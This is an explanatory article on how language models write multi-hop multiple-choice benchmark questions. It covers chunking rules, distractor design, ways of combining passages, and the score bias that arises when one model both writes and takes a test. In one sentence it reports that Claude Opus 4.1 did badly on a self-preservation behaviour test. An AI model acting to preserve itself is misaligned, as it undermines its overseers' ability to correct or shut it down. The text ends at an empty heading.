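# Writing multi-hop benchmark questions with language models, and how the choice of writer affects the scores

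## What is a model-written multi-hop question, and why use one?

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions that researchers use to compare language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People used to write most of these questions by hand. Increasingly, a developer gives a strong model some documents, has it write both the questions and the answers, and uses them to score other models and sometimes the model that wrote them. Multi-hop questions are a demanding kind of test question that takes at least two steps, or hops, to answer. Each hop involves finding or inferring a fact, and the hops depend on different pieces of evidence.

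An item is a multiple-choice question with its options and its recorded answer, which is called the key. The key may not be the right answer, because the item's writer may have made a mistake. The wrong options are called distractors, and a good one tempts someone who half knows the material.

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, give a compact example. "Who was the first President of Namibia?" is a single-hop question: one sentence in one article settles it, and the answer is Sam Nujoma. "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" takes two hops, because the reader has to find Nujoma first and then look up who followed him. MuSiQue's own questions take free-text answers, but as a multiple-choice item the second one might look like this:

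> Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?
>
> A. Sam Nujoma
> B. Hifikepunye Pohamba (key)
> C. Hage Geingob
> D. Nangolo Mbumba

All four men have been president of Namibia, so no option looks absurd. Option A is the answer to the first hop, so a model that stops there will pick it.

Whether a question is multi-hop depends on the documents as much as on the wording. If an article in the collection mentions that Pohamba took over from Nujoma, the country's first president, that one sentence is enough to answer the question without a second hop. A model that learned the succession in training can answer without any documents. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), who built *HopWeaver* to write multi-hop questions automatically, call a question "pseudo multi-hop" if it looks like a chain but can be answered from a single document.

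### Four roles, often one model

A language model can have four roles in such a benchmark. The question writer writes the items. The checker decides whether each item is sound enough to include. The tested model answers the items and receives the published score. The judge grades free-text answers. Multiple-choice items need no judge, since code can compare the chosen letter with the key.

One model often fills several of these roles. In *MultiHop-RAG*, Tang and Yang (2024) built a test for systems that look up passages before they answer. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 rephrase sentences from news articles as self-contained claims, then combine two to four claims about a shared entity or topic into each question and write the answer. GPT-4 also checked every finished question, for instance on whether it used all the evidence, and Tang and Yang reviewed a sample by hand. GPT-4 was also one of the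 six models tested.

Bloom, an open-source tool from Anthropic, tests models' behaviour rather than their knowledge, such as how readily they play along with a user's delusions. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) used Claude Opus 4.1 to invent the scenarios, play the user and grade the transcripts, and also included it among the tested models. On Anthropic's published chart, the Claude models score best overall. Opus 4.1 does badly on self-preservation, one of the four behaviours, so it was not simply giving itself good scores. Claude models may in fact behave better, but the chart alone can't show this because a Claude model wrote and judged the test.

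### Why hand the writing to a model?

Benchmarks become saturated over time, meaning that the best models all score about the same and the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models on 60 text benchmarks with the gap that chance could produce. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the observed gap divided by its standard error, so the index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which corresponds to a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors.

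That count is less certain than it looks, because Akhtar and colleagues treat a test of n items as though it had only √n. A 10,000-item benchmark therefore counts as 100 items, which increases the score gaps expected by chance. When they used the full n, the benchmarks kept nearly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical orderings), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

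The study has mixed implications for model-written questions. Larger test sets saturate less, and a model can write a large test set cheaply. Fully synthetic benchmarks currently look unsaturated, but that may be because they are young, since older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. However, expert-curated benchmarks held up better than others of comparable age.

Old questions also leak. Test items circulate on the web, which goes into training data, so a model can recite an answer instead of working it out. This is called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models (models without the later training that makes a chatbot). Each model received a few solved examples and one test question, and kept generating text after the answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out other questions from the same test, with their options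 and answers. It reproduced 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of school-level science questions, and 35% of GPQA-Main. The other three models reproduced no complete item from either.

Losing GPQA is serious. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), domain experts wrote its 448 four-option science questions to resist a web search, and skilled non-experts with half an hour online got only 34% right. When *Benchleaking* gave no credit for leaked items, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since ERNIE might have solved some of those items unaided. But it wrote out questions that were not in its input, which is hard to explain unless it had trained on them.

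New questions from new documents avoid the problem for a while, but once they are public, they can leak into training data like any others. Tang and Yang used news from late September to late December 2023, after the training cutoffs of some models widely used at the time.

Replacing questions by hand is slow and expensive. For *QuALITY* (2021), a set of four-option questions about long passages, researchers hired 22 writers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. They paid about $21 an hour and ran two validation tasks on the results. By contrast, *FinInteract* (2026), a benchmark of model-written finance questions, cost $0.31 per accepted item in fees for model calls, even though only about one candidate passage in nine yielded an item. The pipeline in *MMBench-Live* (2026) refreshes a 6,000-item test of image understanding in an hour or two for about $30.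 *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) puts the cost of its model-written benchmark below $1,000, compared with at least $500,000 for GDPval, OpenAI's human-built benchmark of professional tasks.

These comparisons are rough. The $0.31 excludes the cost of having people spot-check 10–20% of the accepted items. The GDPval figure is an outside estimate, made with low-to-medium confidence. The savings are also worth less if the items are wrong. A manual check of MMBench-Live found about 96% of sampled answers correct, and at that rate about 240 of 6,000 items would have wrong answer keys. Even so, a cost gap of several hundredfold would remain large after substantial corrections.

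The items that still separate the top models are the hardest ones, and Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that the price of writing them rises ever more steeply as models improve. The steepness is an assumption of their model, not a finding, and their labour-market data come from micro1, a company that sells expert labour, so I would not rely on their cost curve. But I think their underlying point is fair: the prices above don't show whether a model can write an item hard enough to separate models as strong as itself.

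### From crowd workers to models

People wrote the multi-hop benchmarks that later work builds on. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) showed crowd workers pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and asked for questions that needed both. Arbitrary pairs rarely gave a sensible question, so for most of the set they chose pairs in which one article links to the other. In "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?", the link is Thom Yorke, whom they call the bridge entity. They collected 112,779 questions and set aside 18,089 of them as mostly single-hop. Others then found shortcuts in the remaining questions. One asks for the satirical novel that made the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect* famous. The supplied text mentions only one person known for a satirical novel, so a model can answer without working out that the author is Kurt Vonnegut. Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue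 to prevent such shortcuts. They chained single-hop questions from existing datasets and filtered out chains in which a model could still answer a later step with the earlier answer removed. People then phrased each remaining chain as one question, giving about 25,000 questions of two to four hops. Both sets are still in use. *KGCaRe* (2026) uses 500 HotpotQA questions in its experiments, and *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses 2,417 from MuSiQue.

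Models took over the writing in stages. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write tests of other models' behaviour, and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) cites Perez's work from that period as an early case of evaluations in which models play a role. MultiHop-RAG followed in 2024, with 2,556 questions over 609 news articles. In *MHTS*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2025) objected that MultiHop-RAG offered no control over difficulty, and built a method that composes a many-fact answer before writing the question. HopWeaver removed people from the process, and YourBench writes questions from any documents a user supplies. Researchers who test behaviour still use fixed question sets, but they now have generators as well. Bloom produces new scenarios on each run. In Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, one model improvises a conversation with the tested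 model and another grades the transcript. Anthropic has used it on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 the company passed Petri to an evaluation nonprofit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Its stated aim was for others to see the results as neutral, though whoever runs Petri still has to choose the model that improvises the conversation.

### Sound items, fair comparisons

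Any benchmark written by a model raises the questions of whether its items are sound and whether the choice of writer distorts the comparison between the tested models.

Soundness can mostly be checked one item at a time. The key has to be right, no other option can be defensible, and answering the question has to require every hop. The item should also have grounding, meaning that a reader can trace the key to stated text in the source. Machine-written sets can do well on these criteria when other models judge them. Five model judges rated 96% of HopWeaver's bridge questions as truly multi-hop when Google's Gemini-2.5-flash wrote them, against 93% for HotpotQA and 91% for MuSiQue. But Shen and colleagues used samples of 100 questions, which are too small for a three-point gap to mean much. They also chose their judges for giving the same verdict repeatedly, not for agreeing with people,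 so the judges could be consistently wrong.

The writer's identity can matter even when every item is correct, because different models write different tests from the same brief. Gupta and colleagues had several models write political queries using the same definition of bias. GPT-5's queries were largely neutral, while xAI's Grok 4 produced more with a Democratic charge than any other model. Such differences matter for a ranking only if they help some tested models more than others. Self-bias is the extra score a model gets on items it wrote, beyond what its ability on neutral items predicts. Family bias is the equivalent for items written by another model in its family.

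Unsound items can also bias scores in favor of the model that wrote them. Suppose a model writes the question on the false assumption that Geingob succeeded Nujoma, and records C as the correct answer. When the same model is tested, it picks C and scores a point, while a better-informed model that picks B is marked wrong.

A model family is the set of models that one developer releases under one line, such as GPT, Claude or Qwen. Training lineage is what a model inherits from others, whether through shared base weights (the learned numbers it started from), shared data, or training on another model's outputs. The two often coincide, but not always. For example, a start-up could take Qwen's public weights, train them further on answers from a GPT model, and sell the result under a new name. The model would then belong to a new family, but it would descend from both Qwen and GPT, which its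 name wouldn't show. A benchmark that GPT wrote might therefore suit it well.

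## How does a document become a set of multiple-choice questions?

To turn a document into multiple-choice questions, the question writer chooses which facts to ask about, how to word each question and which wrong answers to offer. The software around the writer limits these choices by controlling how much of the document the writer reads and what instructions it receives. Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues (2025), in *YourBench*, describe an open-source program that generates questions from any set of documents, and they published its prompts in full.

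The program converts each file to text, cuts the text into chunks and has a model summarise the whole document. It then sends each chunk and the summary to one or more question writers and collects their questions in a fixed format.

### From files to text

Source documents are usually web pages, PDFs and Word files. YourBench converts them to markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings, lists and tables. If a document has pictures, a model that can read images (Qwen2.5-VL, with 72 billion parameters) adds a short description of each to the text. The question writer receives only these descriptions, so its questions about a picture are limited to what the description contains.

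Benchmark makers also have to decide which parts of a document to leave out. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, wrote tests from five textbooks on machine learning and finance. They removed the end-of-chapter exercises so that the writer wouldn't copy existing problems, and the introductory chapters because those tended to yield generic, easy questions. A person then compared the extracted text with the books. This check matters because if the conversion misreads an exponent, the error can end up in the answer key, and every model that uses the right formula then loses a point.

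### The chunking rule

A chunk is a passage cut from the document and given to the question writer. YourBench tries to cut where the subject changes. A small model first turns each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The program then compares each sentence with the next one by cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b:

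cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of a's squared entries. The formula gives 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and a value close to 0 when the sentences are barely related.

The user sets a minimum length, a maximum length and a similarity threshold. Lengths are in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models read. After each sentence, the program ends the chunk if it is already longer than the minimum and at least one of these conditions holds:

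- the similarity to the next sentence is below the threshold;
- adding the next sentence would take the chunk over the maximum.

The invented document below has six sentences. The minimum is 20 tokens, the maximum is 40 and the threshold is 0.5. Real token limits would be far larger, and all the numbers in the table are made up.

| Sentence | Tokens | Chunk so far | Similarity to next | Cut after it? |
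|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Arden Bridge opened in 1931. | 8 | 8 | 0.45 | No, too short |
| 2. Its designer, Ines Falk, had trained as a shipbuilder. | 11 | 19 | 0.66 | No, too short |
| 3. She joined the deck plates with rivets, as shipyards did. | 12 | 31 | 0.31 | Yes, the subject changes |
| 4. Tolls paid for the bridge's upkeep until 1968. | 11 | 11 | 0.70 | No, too short |
| 5. That year the county abolished them and took over repairs. | 12 | 23 | 0.62 | Yes, sentence 6 would make 41 |
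| 6. It now spends two million a year on the work, mostly to replace rusted rivets. | 18 | 18 | – | End of document |

The similarity after sentence 1 is already below the threshold, but the program doesn't cut there because the chunk would be shorter than the minimum length. A cut there would separate "Its designer" from the sentence about the bridge, and the phrase would make no sense. After sentence 5, the program cuts even though the next sentence continues the same subject, because the chunk would otherwise grow too long. The third chunk therefore opens with "It now spends two million a year on the work", and a reader of that chunk alone can't tell who is spending the money or on what.

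A chunk can also exceed the maximum, because the program doesn't consider a cut until the chunk has passed the minimum. For example, a 30-token sentence after sentence 2 would join the chunk and bring it to 49 tokens.

### Why cut a document that would fit whole?

Shashidhar and colleagues split documents into pieces because models can overlook material in long inputs and do worse as the input grows. They based this on research from 2023 and 2024, and that reason is probably weaker now. Current models can read a long report in one go, and in 2026 Islam and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro whole textbook chapters.

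In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) accept that a modern model can take in a whole document, but they split it into chunks so that the questions cover all of it. A writer that has to produce 200 questions about a report could take most of them from the introduction, but not if it has to write a few about each of thirty sections. This is an argument for the design rather than a measured effect, but it should hold for longer because it doesn't depend on the model being bad at reading. Small chunks also let the program run many requests at once and make a quotation easier to trace.

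However, cutting a document can separate a passage from the sentence that explains its pronouns, as in the third chunk above, or a table from the paragraph that gives its units. It also separates facts that would make a good multi-hop question. Someone who reads the whole Arden document could ask which trade's methods left the county with its bill for rusted rivets, but the answer needs both the first and third chunks. YourBench joins several chunks so that such questions can still be written.

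The document summary is meant to restore some of the lost context. YourBench has DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open-weight model, take notes on the full text and then write a summary, typically of three to five sentences. If the summary mentions that the county maintains the Arden Bridge, a writer can make sense of the third chunk. A few sentences can't do this for every chunk of a long document. Because all the writers read the same summary, DeepSeek-V3 also has some influence over every item, even when the writers come from several companies.

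### What the prompt has to specify

The published YourBench prompt is several pages long, and by default it produces free-text answers. A user who wants multiple-choice items has to change it. A compact prompt for such items could look like this:

> You are writing an exam for specialists. Below are a document's title, a summary and one passage. First make notes on what the passage establishes. If it contains only menus, adverts or legal boilerplate, write no questions. Otherwise write as many questions as the passage can support. Mix factual, comparison and cause-and-effect questions, and aim for a difficulty of 6 to 8 out of 10. Every question must make sense to a reader who has never seen the passage. Name people, places and dates in full, never mention "the text", and don't give the answer away. Offer four options, exactly one of them right. Base each wrong option on a mistake a half-informed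 reader might make. Keep it close to the right option in length and style, and make sure it is false. Return these fields for each item: reasoning, type, difficulty, question, options, key, quotes. Copy each quote word for word from the passage.

From the first Arden chunk, a writer might return this (with a low difficulty score, since the passage offers little to work with):

> **Type:** factual
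> **Difficulty:** 3
> **Question:** In which trade did Ines Falk, the designer of the Arden Bridge, train?
> **Options:** A. Railway engineering; B. Shipbuilding; C. Architecture; D. Steelmaking
> **Key:** B
> **Quotes:** "Its designer, Ines Falk, had trained as a shipbuilder."

YourBench offers the model writing the questions ten question types, including factual, counterfactual and false-premise, and lets it use whichever suit the passage. Without such guidance, models seem to drift towards definition questions. In *Pro-QuEST*, Gollapalli, Hakam and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash write questions from two textbooks for Cisco's networking certification exams, then compared these questions with Cisco's own. Questions about the features of specific products were about twice as common in the advanced exam as in GPT-4o's set, while GPT-4o wrote more definition questions, which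 models answer correctly more often. Each small model in the study answered 32–43% of the model-written questions correctly, against 10–16% of the exam questions. Naming a question type in the prompt looked like a promising remedy, but the evidence for it was only anecdotal.

The writer can aim for a difficulty level and rate its own items, but its ratings don't measure how hard the items actually are. Islam and colleagues dropped their easy and medium settings after early trials because the questions mostly tested simple recall and did little to distinguish between models. They then requested only hard questions, but expert reviewers still found that the items ranged from easy to hard.

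Each question has to make sense without the passage, because the tested model usually won't have it. One faulty item that Majurski and Matuszek found begins "Based on the descriptions provided" and asks whether the text mentions a self-healing capability, which nobody could answer without the textbook page. YourBench's prompt forbids phrases such as "according to the document", but removing the phrase doesn't help if the question still depends on the passage.

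Questions can also include too much detail. Majurski and Matuszek found that models roughly tended to score higher on longer questions than on the human-written questions for the same passages. GPT-4.1-mini wrote some of the longest questions, and nearly every model scored close to 100% on its test. The researchers suspect that the extra detail steers the tested model towards the answer.

Because the quotations are exact, code can search for them in the chunk. A match proves that the sentence is there, but not that it supports the key. A writer could quote the sentence about Ines Falk's training and still record architecture as the answer.

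YourBench collects items as JSON, a text format with named fields that code can read. It requests this format in the prompt instead of using the features some companies offer to enforce one, so it works with almost any model.

### Writing wrong answers

A distractor has to be tempting but wrong, and these two aims conflict. Majurski and Matuszek published a pair of questions that shows this, each written by a different model on the same topic and from the same passage about antibiotics.

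GPT-4.1-mini's question is about how the overuse of antibiotics, particularly in livestock, contributes to bacterial resistance. The three distractors are that limited use reduces resistance, that access to antibiotics prevents it, and that livestock play no significant part. All three contradict the question, so a careful reader who knows no biology can rule them out. Poor distractors may therefore explain some of the high scores on GPT-4.1-mini's test, in addition to the length of its questions.

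Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrote a question about the "primary mechanism" by which antibiotic use in livestock leads to resistant bacteria in humans. All four options are mechanisms, so the wording of the question rules none of them out. The intended answer is selective pressure, in which the drugs kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. But one distractor, the transfer of resistant bacteria from animals to people through food, also happens. It is wrong only because the question says "primary", and an expert could reasonably object. These distractors are better, but they also make the question easier to dispute.

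Islam and colleagues deal with this by prompting for distractors that result from skipping a step, misapplying a formula or overlooking a condition. Suppose a £200 coat is marked down by 10% and then marked up by 10%. The right price is £198. A solver who assumes that the two changes cancel out gets £200, one who forgets the markdown gets £220, and one who forgets the markup gets £180. Each distractor is tempting for a known reason and is certainly wrong. The method suits calculations and procedures best. A question such as the one about Ines Falk has no sequence of steps to get wrong, so the writer has to use other plausible trades instead.

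Their items also have a fifth option, always "None of the above". It prevents a solver from finding the answer by elimination alone, but it can penalize a correct solver when the key is wrong. If the correct price is £198 but the writer calculates £196 and doesn't list £198, a solver who gets £198 will choose "None of the above" and lose the point.

### Several writers, one pool

YourBench can send the same chunk to several models and pool their questions, on the assumption that different models notice different things. To see how writers differ, Shashidhar and colleagues had 26 models write questions about documents published after 1 March 2025. Twenty trained annotators rated a sample of 2,000 questions, with three annotators rating each one. A question counted as valid if most of its annotators found it clear, sensible and answerable from the source. On average, about 85% were valid.

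The writers did differ in how valid and varied their questions were. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest share of valid questions, 96%, but the lowest variety score, 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen2.5-32B had the highest variety score, 0.93, with 81% of its questions valid. DeepSeek-V3 scored high on both, with 0.90 for variety and 90% valid. A benchmark written by o3-mini alone would therefore have mostly valid questions but little variety, and mixing writers is a reasonable way to add more.

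Pooling doesn't weight the writers equally, though. The prompt doesn't fix the number of questions, so a model that writes more gets a larger share. If three writers produce ten, four and two questions per chunk, the first has written 62.5% of the pool. A quota for each writer would fix this, but it wouldn't help with shared training lineage. The 26 models included several that DeepSeek made by training Qwen or Llama models on the outputs of its R1, and a pool of R1 and those models would be less varied than a pool of the same number of unrelated models.

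Shashidhar and colleagues made new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, using a few Wikipedia pages per subject. Each subject took under five minutes and cost less than $2, for a total under $15. The standard errors they published imply roughly 5,500 questions, so each question cost less than a third of a cent. The number of questions per subject ranged from 71 in astronomy to around 1,850 in world religions. Averaging over questions instead of subjects would therefore give world religions about a third of the weight instead of a seventh.

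### Topics first, or a solution first

In YourBench, the model reads the chunk and writes the items in a single request. Majurski and Matuszek split the work into two steps. They use the document's own sections as chunks, and the model first lists the topics in a section that an exam for experts should cover. Then, for each topic, it gets the section again and writes one question, the answer and a justification. The justification is meant to make the model less likely to record a wrong answer, and it isn't included in the test.

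The topic list stops the writer from repeatedly asking about the most obvious fact. It also makes the size of the test fairly predictable. A paper on prosthetic hands yielded 210 questions, at 7.7 topics per section. A paper on benchmark contamination yielded 194, and the US government's AI Action Plan yielded 235. An average run with GPT-4.1, the most expensive model used, cost about $16. Writing the questions and testing models on them each took half of the computing.

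Majurski and Matuszek had OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b write free-text questions from six textbooks, then checked 120 of them by hand. The question and answer were sound in 111 cases, an error rate of 7.5%, though with a sample this small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%. The source passage fully supported 104 of the 120, but only 14 of the 20 in physics. Often the writer had added correct facts from its own memory. Such questions test those facts as well as the document's contents, which is one way a writer's own knowledge can get into a benchmark that is supposed to come from documents.

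They suggest adding a checker to the writing loop, and Islam and colleagues built a system with one. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the writer and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 is the checker. The writer reads a whole chapter and makes structured notes on its concepts, rules and procedures, and on which of them depend on which. It works out a solution first and then writes a question that the solution answers. The solution is a graph in which each node is an intermediate result and each link is an operation that leads to the next. For the coat, the graph would run from £200 to £180 to £198, though the prompt requires at least four to six connected steps and more than one concept from the chapter. When Islam and colleagues had the model write questions directly, many were only loosely related to the chapter.

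The writer and the checker then take turns on the draft. The writer adds any missing definitions, and the checker goes through the solution and confirms that exactly one option matches the result. The writer then cuts unnecessary words and mentions of the textbook, and the checker accepts or rejects the question. A rejected question goes back to the writer with the reasons, up to three times.

The system produced 2,080 drafts from 84 chapters. The checker accepted 1,890 at the first final check and another 116 after repairs, and the system abandoned eight. The published counts don't account for the other 66. Removing near-duplicates left 1,854 items. The model calls cost $514.76, which is $6.13 per chapter and about 28 cents per item, close to FinInteract's 31 cents.

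| | *YourBench* | Majurski and Matuszek | Islam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the writer reads | One or more chunks and a summary | One section and one topic | A whole chapter and structured notes |
| Step before the question | Notes on the chunk | List of topics | Full solution |
| Guard against wrong keys | Exact quotes | Written justification | Second model, up to three retries |
| Items | About 5,500 for seven subjects | 194–235 per document | 1,854 from 84 chapters |
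| Cost | Under $15 | About $16 per run, including testing | $514.76 |

Experts who worked through 202 randomly chosen items from the chapter-based tests found three wrong keys, or 1.5%. This is much lower than 7.5%, but the checker isn't the only reason, since Gemini 3.1 Pro is also a far stronger writer than gpt-oss-120b. All three errors were in machine learning items, and each involved a missing or misapplied constant or scaling factor. The checker's instructions may have contributed, because they direct it to validate the solution it receives and not to solve the problem from scratch, and a dropped constant is easy to miss in an otherwise fluent solution.

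Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the 12 models that Islam and colleagues tested. It got 98–100% of the machine learning items right at each of four levels of reasoning, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 87–90%. Because Gemini wrote these questions and worked out the original solutions, its lead is weak evidence that it is better at machine learning, though it may well be.

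## How are passages combined so that a question needs all of them?

Software can combine facts from different passages into one question by drawing chunks at random, finding documents that share an entity, merging related claims into larger ones, or following the links in a graph of facts. Each method gives the question writer several passages, but none guarantees that a reader will need all of them to answer the question.

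### Random combination

*YourBench* uses the simplest method. The user sets a minimum and maximum number of hops. The program draws a number between those limits, picks that many chunks uniformly at random from the document, and joins their text. The prompt says that questions should "ideally" combine ideas from several chunks.

Most chunks have little to do with each other. A document with 100 chunks has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 possible pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each chunk has a useful connection to three others, meaning that an inference could build on both chunks. Then only 150 pairs are useful, and a random draw finds one of them about 3% of the time. Longer chains are rarer. At most 300 of the 161,700 possible sets of three chunks, or about 0.2%, form a connected chain. Even with ten connections per chunk, only about 10% of pairs would be useful.

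A writer that receives two unrelated chunks can write no question, ask about only one chunk, or join two separate questions. One of *YourBench*'s published "multi-hop" examples asks how a man's disarming of a robber at a Michigan juice shop changed the community's view of him and its sense of security. The source is one short news story, and both supporting quotations are from the shop's owner, so there is no chain of facts to follow. Human raters marked the item as valid, but their criteria didn't require a question to need several passages, so the 85% validity rate doesn't show how many of *YourBench*'s multi-hop questions really are multi-hop.

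Random combination could still work as a cheap first step if developers had a reliable way to recognise the good questions. Each question costs a third of a cent, so a developer could throw away 97 of every 100 and pay about 11 cents for each one kept.

Choosing related passages helps but isn't always enough. *OCC-RAG* (2026) builds its questions from a graph of facts because many passages have plenty of facts but no entity that could serve as a bridge. *CRIT* (2026) shows what can go wrong without a graph, even when the material is related. A model received an image's caption and the accompanying paragraph, and had to write a question that needed both. In one failure, the model described the image in the question itself, so the paragraph alone was enough to answer it. In another, the wording suggested several steps but the answer took only one. These two cases were selected, so they don't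 show how often such failures happen.

### A shared entity or attribute

HopWeaver, the system that Shen and colleagues built, starts with one document and searches for a partner. For a bridge question, it works like this:

1. A model picks an entity in a random Wikipedia article that other articles probably discuss, and writes a search query for further information about it.
2. A search engine finds candidate articles, and a second program re-sorts them.
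3. The model writes two sub-questions. The answer to the first is the bridge entity. The second names that entity and asks for something found only in the other article.
4. The model merges the two, replacing the entity's name with a description. If this fails, it tries the next candidate.
5. Another model accepts, edits, rewrites or rejects the result.

The search in step 2 scores each candidate d as follows:

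score(d) = 0.87 × sim(query, d) − 0.03 × sim(source, d) − 0.10 × (highest similarity to an article already chosen)

The second term is meant to avoid articles that repeat the source, but its weight is too small to change the order often. Together, the two penalties barely raised the share of documents that led to a valid question, from 70.1% with an ordinary search to 70.9%. Re-sorting the candidates raised the share to 74.0%, and training the re-sorting program on earlier successes and failures raised it to 75.3%.

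HopWeaver also writes comparison questions. A model lists a few attributes of an entity, such as a composer's date of birth, and looks for another entity to compare on one of them. One example is whether Mihály Mosonyi or Franz Liszt was born first. The two dates can be looked up separately, but both are needed to answer the question.

Shen and colleagues require that no single document connects the two ends of a chain. A model checks this while it writes the question, but the published steps don't include searching the rest of Wikipedia for a document that connects them.

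Shen and colleagues tested 100 questions of each type on four models, first with no documents and then with all the supporting documents. GPT-4o's exact-match score rose from 29% to 51% on bridge questions and from 69% to 94% on comparisons. Without documents, the other three models scored 47–50% on comparisons, about what they would get by guessing between two names. The gains show that the documents help, and Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that the questions need multi-hop reasoning. But they never tested the models with only one of the two documents, which might have been enough.

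A bridge question can sometimes be answered from only one of its articles. One published example describes how the median arcuate ligament forms and asks which condition results from compression by it. The answer is "median arcuate ligament syndrome", so a model that has only the first article can answer correctly by naming the ligament and adding "syndrome".

### A tree of claims

In MHTS, Lee and colleagues worked from the answer back to the question. They split Dickens's *David Copperfield* into 505 chunks and had a model extract short factual claims from each. Software then grouped claims with similar embeddings, and the model merged claims within a group into a larger one. They repeated this with the merged claims to build a tree, with simple facts at the bottom and more complex statements further up. The model then turned a merged claim into a question and expanded the claim into a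 full answer, using up to six chunks.

To measure difficulty, a model splits the claim into separate pieces of evidence and matches each one to the chunks. It discards a piece with no match as an invention, unless the neighbouring pieces imply it. The difficulty score is:

D = h − λs

Here h is the number of pieces, which Lee and colleagues call hops, and s is the average cosine similarity between the question and its supporting chunks. The scaling factor λ is 1 by default. Similarity lowers the score because a search more easily finds chunks that resemble the question. A question with three pieces scores 2.4 if the similarity is 0.6, and 2.7 if it is 0.3.

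In practice s lies between 0 and 1, so with λ = 1, s only affects the order of questions that have the same number of pieces. A three-piece question always ranks at least as high as a two-piece one, however easy its evidence is to find.

Lee and colleagues compared their reference answers with those of a simple system that looks up three chunks and answers from them. GPT-4o picked the better answer. The share of wins for the reference answers had a correlation of 0.93 with the hop count and 0.99 with D. These figures look stronger than they are, for three reasons:

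- GPT-4o judged how comprehensive, varied and useful the answers were, not whether they were correct, and the reference answers could draw on twice as many chunks.
- Both correlations are between group averages, which hide the variation between individual questions.
- The hop-count groups included one with only nine questions, while every difficulty group had 90. Equal groups alone would make the second trend smoother.

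The hop count also measures how many facts an answer contains, not how many steps depend on each other. One printed example is a question about Emily's relationship to the person beside her on a departing ship. A single passage puts her "at her uncle's side", so the question doesn't require combining passages. In another example, the answer labelled as the reference is wrong and the one labelled as the simple system's is right. The accompanying text describes them the other way round, so the labels may be swapped.

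### Paths through a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as links between entities, such as "Ines Falk designed the Arden Bridge". A path through several links provides the chain of facts for a question. *Evaluating Multi-Hop Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Khodadad, Shiraee Kasmaee and colleagues, 2025) used this method to write 971 chemistry questions of one to four hops.

One pipeline split the introductions of papers from ChemRxiv, a chemistry preprint server, into chunks of up to 128 words. One model found the chemical entities, and GPT-4o checked them and extracted the relations between them. The pipeline then sampled random paths through these relations, requiring each link in a path to come from a different source text. OpenAI's o3-mini merged one simple question per link into a single question, and another model-based check covered the facts and logic.

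Thirteen models answered 63–84% of the questions correctly with the source texts and 32–48% without them. The answers were free text, so guessing explains little of the 32–48%, and a large share of the questions must have been answerable from memory. o3-mini scored highest without the texts, and Khodadad and colleagues note that it may have had a slight advantage because it wrote the questions.

They also report that, when given the documents, models did only marginally worse on the new questions than on HotpotQA's chemistry questions. But the HotpotQA average includes a score of 0.92% for Mistral Large, which got 74% on the new questions, so that run almost certainly went wrong. Without Mistral Large, the averages are 84% on HotpotQA and 75% on the new set. The graph-built questions are therefore harder, though their source texts are also several times longer.

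A question can be harder without having more hops, and requiring different sources doesn't prevent shortcuts. The printed example follows a path from carbon dioxide to formic acid to carbonylation reactions. It asks which process safely forms carboxylic acids using a substance that is made from carbon dioxide and "known as the simplest carboxylic acid". One of the two passages says that carbonylation makes carboxylic acids and that formic acid can replace toxic carbon monoxide. That is enough to answer the question, so the passage about carbon dioxide is unnecessary.

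Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* that many synthetic multi-hop questions join independent parts that a system can look up in parallel. Their benchmark, Double-Bench, has a separate graph for each document. A model starts at a well-connected entity, picks something a user might want to know, and moves to whichever neighbour fits that aim. At each step it replaces an entity's name with a new sub-question, so each answer leads to the next. A checklist covers whether each step is necessary and has a unique answer, and people review the evidence labels.

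When models received the correct pages, Qwen2.5-VL-32B got 87% of single-hop questions fully right but only 64% of multi-hop ones, and GPT-4o got 68% and 54%. Going from two hops to three did not consistently lower scores. Of four systems that had to find the pages themselves, two did better on three-hop questions than on two-hop ones (38% against 33%, and 55% against 46%) and two did slightly worse.

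Shen, Wang and colleagues suggest this is because the models tended to collect the most distinctive clues from all the hops and look for an answer that fitted them, rather than follow the chain in order. An extra hop gives a model more to find, but it also gives it another clue to the answer.

### Questions that only look multi-hop

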